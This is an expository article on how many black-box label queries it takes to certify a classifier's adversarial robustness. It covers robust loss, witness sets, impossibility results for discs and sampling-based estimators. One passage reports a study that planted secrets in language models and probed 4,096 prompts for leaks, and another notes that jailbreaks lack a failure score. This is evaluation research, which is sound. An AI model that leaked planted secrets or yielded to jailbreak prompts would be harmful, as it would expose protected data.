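# How many queries does it take to certify that a black-box classifier is robust?

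## What does it mean to certify robustness from queries alone?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. Many classifiers that do well on ordinary inputs mislabel them after slight alterations. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) describes the best-known case, from 2013. Szegedy and colleagues changed a photograph of a school bus too slightly for the eye to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the original correctly labelled the altered version an ostrich. Roughly, a classifier is robust if small alterations like this do not cause it to return wrong labels.

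People who use a classifier often did not build it and cannot look inside it. They can only submit an input and read the label it returns. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, posed the problem of certifying robustness with only this access. They assume that the user has no reason to take the supplier's word, though the supplier need not be malicious. The certifier is the user or a third party acting for the user, and each input the certifier submits is a label query. The question is how many label queries the certifier needs.

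### The perturbation region and the robust loss

"Small alteration" needs a definition first. Ashtiani and colleagues attach to every input $x$ a set $\mathcal{U}(x)$, its perturbation region, which contains $x$ itself and every altered version of $x$ that an attacker may use. Usually this is a ball, meaning all points within some distance $r$ of $x$, and the shape of the ball depends on how one measures distance:

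- The $\ell_1$ distance adds up the changes to all coordinates. In the plane its ball is a diamond.
- The $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and its ball in the plane is a disc.
- The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any one coordinate, which makes the ball a square.
- The Hamming distance applies to strings of bits and counts the positions where two strings differ.

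An adversarial point of $x$ is a point in the perturbation region that the classifier labels differently from $x$. Suppose a classifier on the plane returns 1 when $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.2$ and 0 otherwise. Let the input be the origin, which gets label 0, and let the radius be 1. The coordinates of any point in the diamond sum to at most 1, so the whole diamond gets label 0 and the origin has no adversarial point there. The disc contains $(0.7, 0.7)$, at distance about 0.99 from the origin, and the classifier labels that point 1. The square contains $(1, 1)$, which is also labelled 1. Whether the classifier is robust at this input and radius therefore depends on the shape of the perturbation region.

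Now let $y$ be the correct label of $x$ and $h$ the classifier. Ashtiani and colleagues give the pair $(x, y)$ a loss of 1 if any point of the region gets a label other than $y$, and a loss of 0 otherwise:

$$\ell^{\mathcal{U}}(h, x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h(z) \ne y \text{ for some } z \in \mathcal{U}(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The robust loss of the classifier is the average of this quantity over a probability distribution $P$ of labelled inputs. Equivalently, it is the probability that a random input has a wrongly labelled point somewhere in its region. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that, under definitions of this type, such a point counts even if no attacker could feasibly find it.

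An input can add to the robust loss in two ways. Either the classifier gets $x$ itself wrong, in which case the pair lies in the error area, or the classifier changes its label somewhere in $\mathcal{U}(x)$, in which case $x$ lies in the margin area. With two labels these cases cover everything, and the robust loss is the probability of their union:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mathcal{U}}_P(h) = P(\mathrm{err}_h \cup \mathrm{mar}^{\mathcal{U}}_h).$$

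If 8% of inputs fall in the error area, 15% in the margin area and 5% in both, the robust loss is 18%. Because the loss depends on this overlap, knowing the exact sizes of both areas is not enough to tell which of two classifiers is more robust. Ashtiani and colleagues construct a domain of seven points and two classifiers, each with an error area of probability 1/3 and a margin area of probability 1/3. One classifier has a robust loss of 1/3, because its two areas coincide on the inputs that have nonzero probability, and the other has a robust loss of 1/2. Under a second distribution the two classifiers' robust losses are swapped, although all four areas still have probability 1/3.

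### What the certifier has to deliver

The formal definition of certification is modelled on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. In PAC learning, a learner receives random labelled examples from an unknown distribution and must output a classifier with error at most $\epsilon$. The learner may fail with probability at most $\delta$, since a random sample can be unrepresentative, and the guarantee must hold for every distribution.

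The number of examples this takes depends on how rich the class of classifiers is, which learning theorists measure by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line have VC dimension 3. They can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't label any four points in all sixteen. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, and if one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to that dimension.

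Certification keeps $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the demand that the guarantee hold for every distribution, but the classifier is already there and the output is a number. In the definition of Ashtiani and colleagues, a class $\mathcal{H}$ is certifiable for a perturbation region $\mathcal{U}$ if there are an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, a sample size $m(\epsilon, \delta)$ and a query budget $q(\epsilon, \delta)$ such that, for every distribution $P$ and every classifier $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

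$$\left|\mathcal{A}(S, \mathcal{O}_h) - \mathcal{L}^{\mathcal{U}}_P(h)\right| \le \epsilon$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $S$ is a random sample of $m$ inputs and $\mathcal{O}_h$ is the label query oracle, which returns $h(x)$ when the algorithm submits $x$.

The certifier is given the class of possible classifiers, for instance all those that divide the plane along a straight line. It must fix the query budget $q$ before the line and the distribution are chosen. A method that stops after finitely many queries for every line does not qualify if no single limit holds for all lines.

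As printed, the definition gives the certifier a sample $S$ of inputs without their correct labels, which cannot be enough to estimate robust loss. Consider a classifier that always returns 0. Its robust loss is 0 if every correct label is 0, and 1 if every correct label is 1, but the certifier receives the same inputs and the same classifier outputs in both cases. So either the sample must include correct labels, or the certifier must estimate only the margin area, which doesn't depend on them.

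This use of "certify" is also narrower than the usual one in machine learning. Much of the earlier work offers training methods that produce classifiers with a guarantee. Ashtiani and colleagues want to certify an arbitrary classifier, on a distribution that may differ from the one its makers had in mind.

### Why ordinary error is cheap to measure and robustness is not

Suppose for a moment that the certifier only wants the ordinary error rate. It draws $m$ labelled inputs, submits each one, and writes down 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average $\bar{X}$ of $m$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 lands far from its expected value $\mu$:

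$$\Pr\left(|\bar{X} - \mu| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp(-2mt^2).$$

Setting $t = \epsilon$ and making the right-hand side at most $\delta$ gives $m \ge \ln(2/\delta) / (2\epsilon^2)$. To know the error rate with 95% confidence, the certifier needs 738 inputs for a margin of 5 percentage points and 18,445 for a margin of 1 point. Each input takes one query, so the number of queries is of order $1/\epsilon^2$. The formula does not depend on the input dimension or the VC dimension, because the certifier is measuring one fixed classifier rather than choosing among many.

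Each input's robust loss is also 0 or 1, so the same arithmetic applies and 738 inputs are still enough, provided that the certifier can determine the loss for each one. A single query that returns a wrong label shows that the loss is 1. Showing that it is 0 is harder, because the certifier has to know that every point in the region gets the correct label, and a disc has infinitely many points.

In the example above, the points with label 1 fill about 3.5% of the disc around the origin. If the boundary moves out to $x_1 + x_2 = 1.4$, they fill only about 0.06%, but the origin still has adversarial points, so its robust loss is still 1. No matter how many probes return label 0, a thinner sliver of points with label 1 could lie between them, unless the certifier knows enough about the class to rule it out.

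Bit strings have finite perturbation regions, so a certifier could in principle check every point, but this does not help much in practice. A black-and-white 28-by-28-pixel image has about 2.45 trillion versions within Hamming distance 5. For real-valued inputs, the region contains infinitely many points, so a certifier cannot check them all. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, remark that it is unclear how anyone could evaluate a robust loss for such inputs, even with queries, without strong assumptions such as a large margin or a limit on how fast the functions change.

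Under this definition, a certifier must be able to determine the robust loss on any single labelled input, because the guarantee covers every distribution, including one that puts all its probability on that input. The robust loss is then exactly 0 or 1, and any estimate with $\epsilon$ below 1/2 is enough to tell which. Conversely, if $k$ queries are always enough to determine the loss on one input (as they are when there is a witness set of $k$ points, a fixed set whose labels determine the loss), then $km$ queries certify the class. The problem therefore reduces to how many queries a single input requires.

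### Three kinds of query

The literature uses the word "query" for three different questions, and the counts are not comparable.

| Question | Who or what answers | Answer | Who asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which label does the classifier give to $z$? | The classifier under test | $h(z)$ | Certifier, black-box attacker |
| What is the correct label of $z$? | A source of truth, such as a human expert | $c(z)$ | Learner |
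| Where does this predictor fail near $x$? | An attack procedure | A wrongly labelled point, or a statement that none exists | Learner |

The certifier's label queries are of the first kind. An attacker without access to the model's internals makes the same kind of query, but uses it to find an adversarial point, while the certifier uses it to estimate a quantity over a whole distribution.

In the second row, the function being queried is the true labeling function, which learning theorists write as $c$ for "concept". They traditionally call a request for $c(z)$ a membership query, or a local membership query if $z$ has to lie near a training example. The learner is building its own classifier rather than checking one from an untrusted supplier, and it uses the queries to get information about places where it has no data.

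The third kind is much more powerful. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study learners that can call a perfect attack oracle. This oracle takes a whole predictor and a labelled example, and either returns a successful perturbation or correctly reports that none exists. One call therefore determines the robust loss at one input, which a certifier may be unable to do with any number of label queries. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that such an oracle is generally intractable to build, even for simple perturbation regions. They also contrast it with the attackers of Ashtiani and colleagues, which receive the predictor only as a black box.

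*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) introduces local equivalence queries, which resemble the attack oracle in form. The learner asks whether its hypothesis agrees with the ground truth everywhere in a ball around a training example, and receives a counterexample if it does not. These queries differ from the attack oracle in what counts as a counterexample, which the field defines in two ways.

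### Two definitions of robustness

The robust loss defined above compares every label in the region with the correct label of the original input. Gourdeau and colleagues call this constant-in-the-ball robustness, since a classifier achieves it at $x$ only by giving one label, the right one, throughout the ball. The alternative is exact-in-the-ball robustness, where the prediction at each point $z$ has to match the truth at $z$. With $B_\rho(x)$ for the ball of radius $\rho$, the two losses are

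$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\left(\exists z \in B_\rho(x) : h(z) \ne c(x)\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \sim P}\left(\exists z \in B_\rho(x) : h(z) \ne c(z)\right).$$

They agree whenever the true label does not change inside the ball. That is probably the case for photographs of boats and dogs under small perturbations, but it may not be for handwritten digits. Gourdeau's thesis shows a 3 that a few strokes would turn into an 8.

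When the correct label does change within the ball, the two definitions can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bit strings, the correct label is 1 exactly when the first three bits are all 1, and the attacker can flip one bit. A perfect classifier, with $h = c$, has an exact-in-the-ball loss of 0. Its constant-in-the-ball loss is 1/2, because one flip can change the label of every string that starts with three 1s (probability 1/8) and of every string with exactly one 0 among the first three bits (probability 3/8). A classifier that always returns 0 does better on constant-in-the-ball loss and worse on exact-in-the-ball loss. The former is 1/8, from the strings whose correct label is 1, and the latter is 1/2.

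Diochnos and colleagues prefer the exact version, which they call error-region risk, because of such divergences. They also distinguish a third notion, prediction change, which compares $h(z)$ with $h(x)$ and ignores the truth. The probability of a prediction change is the probability of the margin area. Gourdeau and colleagues also work with the exact version, but they think the choice should depend on the problem. In their view, the constant version suits data with a wide gap between the classes, and the exact version suits data with much of its probability near the boundary.

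The constant version is more practical for a certifier because it requires only one correct label per sampled input, plus queries to the classifier. To check the exact version, the certifier would also need correct labels for altered inputs that nobody has labelled, and querying the classifier can't provide those. Ashtiani and colleagues note that the exact version can't be written as a loss $\ell(h, x, y)$, because it depends on the correct label of the altered input.

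The certification results use constant-in-the-ball robustness, as do the attack-oracle results of Montasser and colleagues. The results of Gourdeau and colleagues (2022) on local membership and local equivalence queries use exact-in-the-ball robustness. A bound from one line of work therefore carries over to the other only if the true label is constant across each perturbation region.

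## How many queries are needed if nothing is known about the classifier?

Certifying a class reduces to determining the robust loss at a single input. Suppose the certifier has an input $x$ with correct label 0 and knows nothing about the classifier, so any pattern of labels on the perturbation region is possible.

### Finite regions

Let the region contain $N$ points, including $x$ itself, and run the certifier on a classifier that labels all of them 0. The robust loss is 0, and every query returns 0. Suppose the certifier stops without querying some point $z$. A second classifier that labels $z$ as 1 and agrees with the first everywhere else has robust loss 1 at $x$. The certifier would make the same queries and receive the same answers, so it would return the same verdict on both and be wrong about one. A certifier that is never wrong must therefore query all $N$ points. Choosing each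 query based on earlier answers doesn't reduce this number, since every answer is the same.

A randomized certifier picks its queries partly by chance and is allowed to err. Suppose it makes at most $q$ queries, calls a robust classifier non-robust (a false alarm) with probability at most 1/3, and calls a non-robust classifier robust (a miss) with probability at most 1/3. Choose $z$ uniformly at random from the region. When the certifier runs on the all-0 classifier, it queries $z$ with probability at most $q/N$. So with probability at least $2/3 - q/N$ it answers "robust" without querying $z$, and it would wrongly give the same answer for the classifier that labels only $z$ as 1. The probability of a miss is at most 1/3, so $q \ge N/3$.

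A more careful count gives $N/2$. The choice of $z$ is independent of the certifier's random choices, so the chance that it answers "robust" and also misses $z$ is at least $\frac{2}{3}(1 - q/N)$. Some certifiers do get by with $N/2$ queries. One of them answers "not robust" a third of the time without looking, and otherwise queries a random half of the points and reports what it finds. With a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ and a miss rate of at most $\beta$, the same argument gives

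$$q \ge \left(1 - \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\right) N.$$

At 5% for each error rate this is about 95% of $N$, so randomizing saves almost nothing once the certifier has to be reliable.

For an input of 100 bits and an attacker who can flip up to three of them, the region contains

$$1 + 100 + 4{,}950 + 161{,}700 = 166{,}751$$

points. A certifier that is never wrong needs all 166,751 queries, and one with 5% error rates needs at least 157,975. Estimating the robust loss to within 5 percentage points takes 738 inputs, as calculated earlier, so checking every region exhaustively would take about 123 million queries. If the attacker can flip five bits, each region grows to about 79 million points.

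The lower bound assumes the worst case, a single bad point. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how often partial checks miss leaks in a less extreme setting. They planted secrets in language models and, for each secret, recorded the responses to all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set. In 30 cases, at least one prompt made the model reveal its secret. A tester who tried 256 of the prompts at random would find no leak in an expected 41% of these cases. If each case had exactly one leaking prompt, the figure would be 94%, so many cases must have had more than one. Even so, finding no leak in 256 prompts was weak evidence that there was none in the full set.

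Reading the model's description instead of querying it doesn't solve the problem in general either. Feng and Stiller prove that deciding whether every prompt is safe is co-NP-complete for models that answer deterministically. Checking a leak that someone has already found is quick, but no efficient method can rule out leaks for all such models unless P = NP. The query bound above doesn't depend on unproved assumptions like P ≠ NP.

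### A simple class that no budget can certify

Digital images have finite regions too. Take a 28-by-28 greyscale image with 256 grey levels, where every pixel is at least 8 levels from both black and white. If each pixel can move by up to 8 levels, the region has $17^{784}$ points, a number with 965 digits. A region this large may as well be treated as continuous, and no finite number of queries is enough for a continuous region if every classifier is possible.

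Ashtiani and colleagues show that restricting the certifier's task to a simple class of classifiers does not always solve the problem. For each point $p$ in the plane, let $h_p$ be the classifier that labels $p$ as 1 and everything else as 0. The class of all these classifiers has VC dimension 1, because its classifiers can give any single point either label, but none of them labels two points 1. Yet the class is not certifiable, even in a weaker sense that they call tolerant certification.

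A tolerant certifier works with two radii, here 1 and $1 + \gamma$. Its estimate must be no more than $\epsilon$ below the robust loss for radius 1 and no more than $\epsilon$ above the robust loss for radius $1 + \gamma$. If the nearest adversarial point to an input lies between the two radii, the certifier may count that input as robust or not. This allows for boundaries that only just touch the region.

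Tolerance doesn't help with single-point classifiers. Suppose all the probability is on the origin, with correct label 0, and every query returns 0. When the certifier stops, it has queried only finitely many points. So $p$ could be an unqueried point inside the smaller disc, which makes the robust loss 1 at both radii, or one beyond the larger disc, which makes the loss 0 at both. No estimate is within $\epsilon < 1/2$ of both values.

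Ashtiani and colleagues only sketch this proof, modeling it on an argument for deterministic certifiers. That argument extends to randomized certifiers because, if $p$ is drawn uniformly from the smaller disc, any finite set of queries has probability zero of including $p$. The same holds for a random $p$ in a ring outside the larger disc.

The result still holds if a small disc replaces the point and the certifier doesn't know how small the disc is. For any fixed number of queries, there is a disc so small that the queries will almost certainly miss it. This answers the possible objection that no real attacker would land on a single point, since a point has no area.

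Learning this class is easy, even though no number of queries is enough to certify an existing classifier. The learner predicts 0 everywhere except at a point it has seen with label 1. If $p$ has probability above 5%, it appears among 60 random examples with probability over 95%. Otherwise, the error is at most 5% even if the learner misses $p$. So 60 labelled examples are enough to learn a classifier with error at most 5%, with probability over 95%.

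The difference arises because mistakes on a set of probability zero don't affect ordinary error, while a single bad point counts in full towards robust loss. A low VC dimension therefore doesn't guarantee that a class can be certified. It isn't necessary either, because if the inputs are integers and the attacker can change an input by at most 1, three queries per input certify any classifier, even though the class of all classifiers has infinite VC dimension. A small witness set for each input is enough, whatever the VC dimension. Straight-line boundaries have such sets when the attacker's region is a diamond, but not when it is a disc.

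### What random sampling does establish

A certifier that knows nothing about the classifier can still learn something from random queries. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of the region that the classifier labels wrongly, measured by volume or by number of points. If $\mu$ is at least $p$, then $n$ independent random samples from the region all come back clean with probability at most

$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}.$$

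If at least a fraction $p$ of the region is bad, the probability that $n$ independent random samples are all clean is at most $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $\delta$ once $n \ge \ln(1/\delta)/p$. That many clean samples therefore show, with confidence $1 - \delta$, that less than a fraction $p$ of the region is bad. Showing that the fraction is below 1% with 99.9% confidence takes 691 clean samples. Showing that it is below 0.1% with 99% confidence takes 4,606, and showing that it is below one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million.

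The number of samples doesn't depend on the input dimension or the class of classifiers. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the same number and shows that adaptive queries are no real improvement when the bad inputs have no pattern that a tester could exploit.

This property is weaker than worst-case robustness. For a single-point classifier with $p$ inside the region, the samples all come back clean and the conclusion about the fraction is correct, since $\mu = 0$, but the robust loss is 1. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposed the weaker property, which it called "probabilistic robustness", as a goal in itself. It argued that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks to satisfy, and that real inputs usually come from chance rather than from an adversary. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*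 (2025), learning with probabilistic robustness takes no more examples than ordinary learning on some problems where worst-case robustness can take arbitrarily many.

### Methods that certify the fraction

The rule for clean samples applies only when no bad sample appears. A tester who finds a few may still want to know whether the fraction of bad inputs is acceptable. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) call this fraction the adversarial density and ask whether it is below a threshold $\theta$ or above $\theta + \eta$. They calculate that estimating the density directly takes more than $12\ln(1/\delta)/\eta^2$ samples, which is over 55 million for $\eta = 0.001$ and 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$).

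Their tool, PROVERO, usually needs far fewer because it tries easy comparisons first. It starts with a wide interval on either side of the threshold, where a small sample is enough to tell the two ends apart, and halves the intervals only if the test is inconclusive. With a threshold of 0.1 and a true density of 0.3, it stops after 4,246 samples. The saving disappears if the density is very close to the threshold. PROVERO needs only the classifier's labels, so a certifier with black-box access can use it.

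Most of the other methods also read the classifier's scores, the numbers from which it picks its label. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use scores to estimate very small fractions by multilevel splitting:

1. Draw 10,000 random points from the region and rank them by how close the classifier comes to changing its label.
2. Keep the top tenth and duplicate them until there are 10,000 points again.
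3. Move each point by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the cut-off.
4. Repeat until the cut-off reaches the decision boundary.

Each round contributes a factor of about 1/10, so a fraction of one in a billion takes about nine rounds.

They tested this on 500 properties of a network with only six inputs. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties could be violated. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property found no violation for 8 of the 172, while splitting found violations for all of them. Ten billion samples without a violation support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the fraction of violations is below 3 in 10 billion, but they don't show that there is no counterexample. Splitting has the same limitation at smaller fractions, because it reports zero once its estimate falls below a preset minimum.

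*SCARCE* (2026) estimates that measuring a failure probability near $10^{-5}$ takes about 100,000 samples with a splitting method and 10 million with plain sampling. Splitting needs a score that rises as failure gets closer. Jailbreaks of language models have no natural score of this kind, so *SCARCE* proposes learning a substitute from data.

Fitting a curve to the classifier's scores takes fewer queries. *RoMA* (2021) records the highest score that any wrong label gets on each of 10,000 randomly perturbed inputs, checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and estimates the probability of a failure from the tail of the fitted curve. This gives an estimate even when few or none of the samples are failures. But it assumes the curve still holds beyond the sampled scores, and an isolated adversarial point would have no effect on the fit.

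In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose *RoMA* as a tool for AI regulation. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability, and sampling would determine whether a system meets it. Levy and Perl report estimates within 1% of exact counts on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, but acknowledge that the normal distribution doesn't always fit, for example with typing errors in the input to language models. They also exclude deliberate attacks, so the certificate covers only reliability under random disturbance. That is reasonable to regulate, but a buyer could easily mistake the certificate for one of robustness as this field uses the term.

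Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) try to get closer to the worst case in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*. Their tool, DeepPAC, uses the sampled scores to fit a linear approximation of the network in the region, with a margin of error $\lambda$. It then finds the point where the approximation comes closest to predicting a wrong label. If the correct label still scores higher there by more than $\lambda$, the tool declares the network "PAC-model robust".

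For $m$ input coordinates, $k$ labels, an error rate $\epsilon$ and confidence $1-\eta$, fitting everything at once takes

$$K \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + (m+1)(k-1) + 1\right)$$

samples. That is about 1.4 million for 28-by-28 images of digits with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.001$. They get by with 10,000 by fitting each label separately and refining only the most important coefficients. The guarantee has the same gap as before, however, because the approximation may be off by more than $\lambda$ on 1% of the region, and the network can do anything there.

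*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies sampling to networks with memory to estimate the share of internal states that lead to unwanted behaviour.

| Work | What the tester reads | Samples | What they establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baluta and colleagues | Labels | 80,424 per image on average for digit networks; about 645,000 to 665,000 for three photograph networks | Whether the bad fraction is below 0.0001 (digits) or 0.001 (photographs), with a tolerance of 0.001 and 99% confidence |
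| Webb and colleagues | Scores | 10,000 points, with up to 1,000 moves each per round | An estimate of the bad fraction, however small, down to a preset minimum |
| Li and colleagues | Scores | 10,000 | A linear approximation that holds on 99% of the region, with 99.9% confidence |
| *RoMA* | Scores | 10,000 | An estimate of the bad fraction, if the scores are normally distributed |
| *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* | Behaviour from sampled internal states | About 20,700 | The share of violating states to within 5 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence |

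### How much a small fraction can hide

In high dimensions, the bad fraction can be only one in a million even when an adversarial point lies very close to the input. For example, suppthe permitted perturbations form a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, centred on the input, and the classifier has a flat boundary at distance 1/2 from the centre, with every point beyond it mislabelled. The attacker needs only half of the permitted distance, so the input is not robust in the worst case.

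To bound the volume beyond the boundary, let $u$ be the point of the boundary nearest to the centre. Any point $z$ of the ball beyond the boundary has a coordinate of at least 1/2 in the direction of $u$, so

$$\|z - u\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,z \cdot u + \|u\|^2 \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

All the bad points therefore fit into a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ around $u$. Volume scales with the $d$-th power of the radius, so they make up at most $0.75^{d/2}$ of the original ball. In 100 dimensions this bound is $0.75^{50}$, or about 6 in 10 million, and the exact fraction is about 4 in 100 million. PROVERO averaged 80,424 samples on digit networks, and that many samples in 100 dimensions would have at most a 4.6% chance of hitting a bad point. With 784 dimensions, as in a 28-by-28 image, the bound is about $10^{-49}$, so random sampling would almost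 never find a bad point, though an attacker who moves in a chosen direction still could.

Something similar happens when the region is a cube, as in the experiments on digit networks, which used the $\ell_\infty$ distance. If the boundary is flat, equally sensitive to every pixel, and lies a fraction $s$ of the radius from the input, then the bad fraction is at most $e^{-ds^2/2}$ by Hoeffding's inequality. With 784 pixels, this is below 1% whenever $s$ is at least 0.11. A tester who accepts a bad fraction of 1% would therefore approve a radius about nine times the distance to the nearest adversarial point.

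Li and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared PROVERO with their own tool, DeepPAC, on 12 digit-recognition networks. They searched for the largest radius that each tool would approve, with an error rate of 1%. PROVERO's radius was usually above 100 on a scale of 255, and larger than the radius at which a standard attack had already succeeded. DeepPAC's mostly fell between a radius that formal verification had proved safe and the radius of the successful attack. This is much better, but it does not prove robustness for any individual image.

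Baluta and colleagues report a result more favourable to sampling. For each image, they found the largest radius at which PROVERO still certified a density below 0.001 and compared it with the smallest perturbation that an attack needed. The average correlation over their networks was 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for another. The two findings are compatible. If boundaries are roughly flat, the approved radius is too large by a similar factor for every image, so it can rank images and networks by robustness even though it greatly overstates the robustness of each. A tester could use it to choose between two networks, but not to promise that an attacker restricted to that radius will fail.

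## When does a finite set of queries suffice?

A half-space classifier in the plane returns 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other. Ashtiani and colleagues show that a few queries per input are enough to certify such classifiers when the perturbation region is a diamond, but that no finite number is enough when it is a disc.

### Four corners are enough for a diamond

Suppose a classifier divides the plane into two classes with a straight line, and the region to certify is the $\ell_1$ ball of radius 1 around an input $x$. This region is a diamond with corners $x \pm (1,0)$ and $x \pm (0,1)$. The points on each side of the line form a convex set, which contains every weighted average of its members. Every point of the diamond is a weighted average of the corners, so if all four corners have the same label, the whole diamond has it. If the corners have different labels, at least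 one has a different label from $x$ and is an adversarial point.

Ashtiani and colleagues also query the centre, which makes five queries per input, or 3,690 for the 738 inputs that give a margin of 5 percentage points. The centre query is redundant, because if every corner gets the correct label then so does $x$, and if any corner gets a wrong one the robust loss is already 1. Without it, 2,952 queries are enough for a margin of 5 points, and 73,780 for a margin of 1 point. As with ordinary error, the number grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$.

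### No budget is enough for a disc

Because a disc has no corners, a line can always cut off a thin sliver that contains none of the finite set of points the certifier queries in the disc. This does not rule out certification, because the certifier may also query points outside the disc and choose each query based on earlier answers. A few well-chosen queries can locate a line quite accurately.

The proof by Ashtiani and colleagues covers these certifiers too. They put all the probability on the origin, with correct label 1, so the certifier only has to decide whether the boundary enters the unit disc. Any line that misses the origin has an equation of the form

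$$u_1 z_1 + u_2 z_2 + 1 = 0,$$

and the classifier returns 1 where the left-hand side is positive. The pair $u = (u_1, u_2)$ describes the line completely, and one can plot it as a point in a second plane, called the dual plane. The line lies at distance $1/\|u\|$ from the origin, so it enters the unit disc exactly when $u$ is outside the unit circle.

Each query $z$ corresponds to the line $\{u : z \cdot u + 1 = 0\}$ in the dual plane. Submitting $z$ reveals the sign of $u \cdot z + 1$, which tells the certifier which side of the line the hidden point $u$ lies on. The certifier must use these answers to determine whether $u$ is inside a circle.

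Suppose an opponent answers the queries without choosing $u$ in advance. The lines drawn so far divide the dual plane into cells, and the answers place $u$ in one of them. At the start the cell is the whole plane, which contains the entire circle. Each new line that crosses the cell splits it in two, and at least one part still contains an arc of the circle. The opponent gives the answer that puts $u$ in that part. When the certifier stops, the cell contains points just inside the circle and points just outside it. All of these points are consistent with every answer, but the robust loss is 0 on one side of the circle and 1 on the other, so the opponent can pick a $u$ that makes the verdict wrong.

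The certifier does make fast progress. An opponent who always keeps the larger part of the circle loses at most half of what remains with each query, and a good query can remove nearly that much. After ten queries, as little as about a third of a degree may be left. For any particular line that is not exactly tangent to the disc, a finite number of queries is enough, but this number grows without limit as the line approaches a tangent, so no fixed number of queries is enough for all lines.

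### Random queries do not help

Ashtiani and colleagues prove this only for deterministic certifiers and leave randomized ones to future work. No proof for randomized certifiers seems to have appeared since. The following argument, which is not from a published source, covers the randomized case.

Let the origin have correct label 0. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to a uniformly random direction, with label 1 on the far side. Its distance from the origin is $1-\eta$ or $1+\eta$ with equal probability, for some small $\eta$. The robust loss is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

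Once the certifier's random choices are fixed, its possible queries form a tree, with a first query, a second query for each possible answer, and so on. With a budget of $q$ queries, the tree contains at most $2^q - 1$ points. The two boundaries produce identical answers unless one of these points lies in the strip between them. As $\eta$ shrinks, the strip narrows to a random tangent to the circle, and any given point lies on at most two tangents. So the probability that the strip contains any of the finitely many points goes to zero, even after averaging over the certifier's random choices. For any budget, the certifier almost always gives the same estimate in both cases when $\eta$ is small enough, so its chance of a wrong verdict is close to 1/2 or higher.

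### Tolerance makes the disc certifiable

The proofs above rely on lines that barely enter the disc or barely miss it. A tolerant certifier, with radii 1 and $1+\gamma$, may give either answer when the line enters the larger disc but not the smaller one. This tolerance did not help with single-point classifiers, but it makes a finite set of queries suffice for half-planes. Ashtiani and colleagues fit a regular polygon between the two circles and query its vertices. If every vertex gets the correct label, so does the whole polygon, including the smaller disc. If any vertex gets a wrong label, the larger disc contains a wrongly labelled point. The certifier may therefore always call the input robust in the first case and non-robust in the second.

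A regular polygon with $k$ vertices on the outer circle contains the inner disc if its sides stay at distance at least 1 from the centre:

$$(1+\gamma)\cos(\pi/k) \ge 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k \ge \frac{\pi}{\arccos\left(1/(1+\gamma)\right)}.$$

For small $\gamma$, the right-hand side is about $\pi/\sqrt{2\gamma}$, so each input needs on the order of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ queries. A tolerance of 10% requires 8 vertices, 1% requires 23, and 0.1% requires 71. The 738 inputs together need 5,904 queries at 10% and 16,974 at 1%.

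No certifier that queries only inside the larger disc can use fewer queries in the worst case. Suppose the classifier returns 0 everywhere in that disc. For every line that enters the inner disc, however slightly, at least one query must lie beyond it, since otherwise a classifier with that line as its boundary could give the same answers. A single query in the larger disc can rule out lines only in a range of directions of width at most $2\arccos(1/(1+\gamma))$. These ranges must cover the full circle, which gives the same minimum $k$.

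### Witness sets

The corners of the diamond are an example of a witness set. In the formal definition of Ashtiani and colleagues, $w(x)$ is a witness set for $x$ if there is a function $f$ such that

$$f\left(h|_{w(x)}\right) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when } x \text{ is in the margin area of } h, \text{ for every } h \in \mathcal{H},$$

where $h|_{w(x)}$ is the list of labels that $h$ gives to the points of $w(x)$. For the diamond, $f$ is 1 unless all four labels are the same. The certifier can write down a witness set before it reads any labels, so it needs no adaptive queries. The polygon vertices have a similar role in tolerant certification, although their labels do not determine the margin area for either radius.

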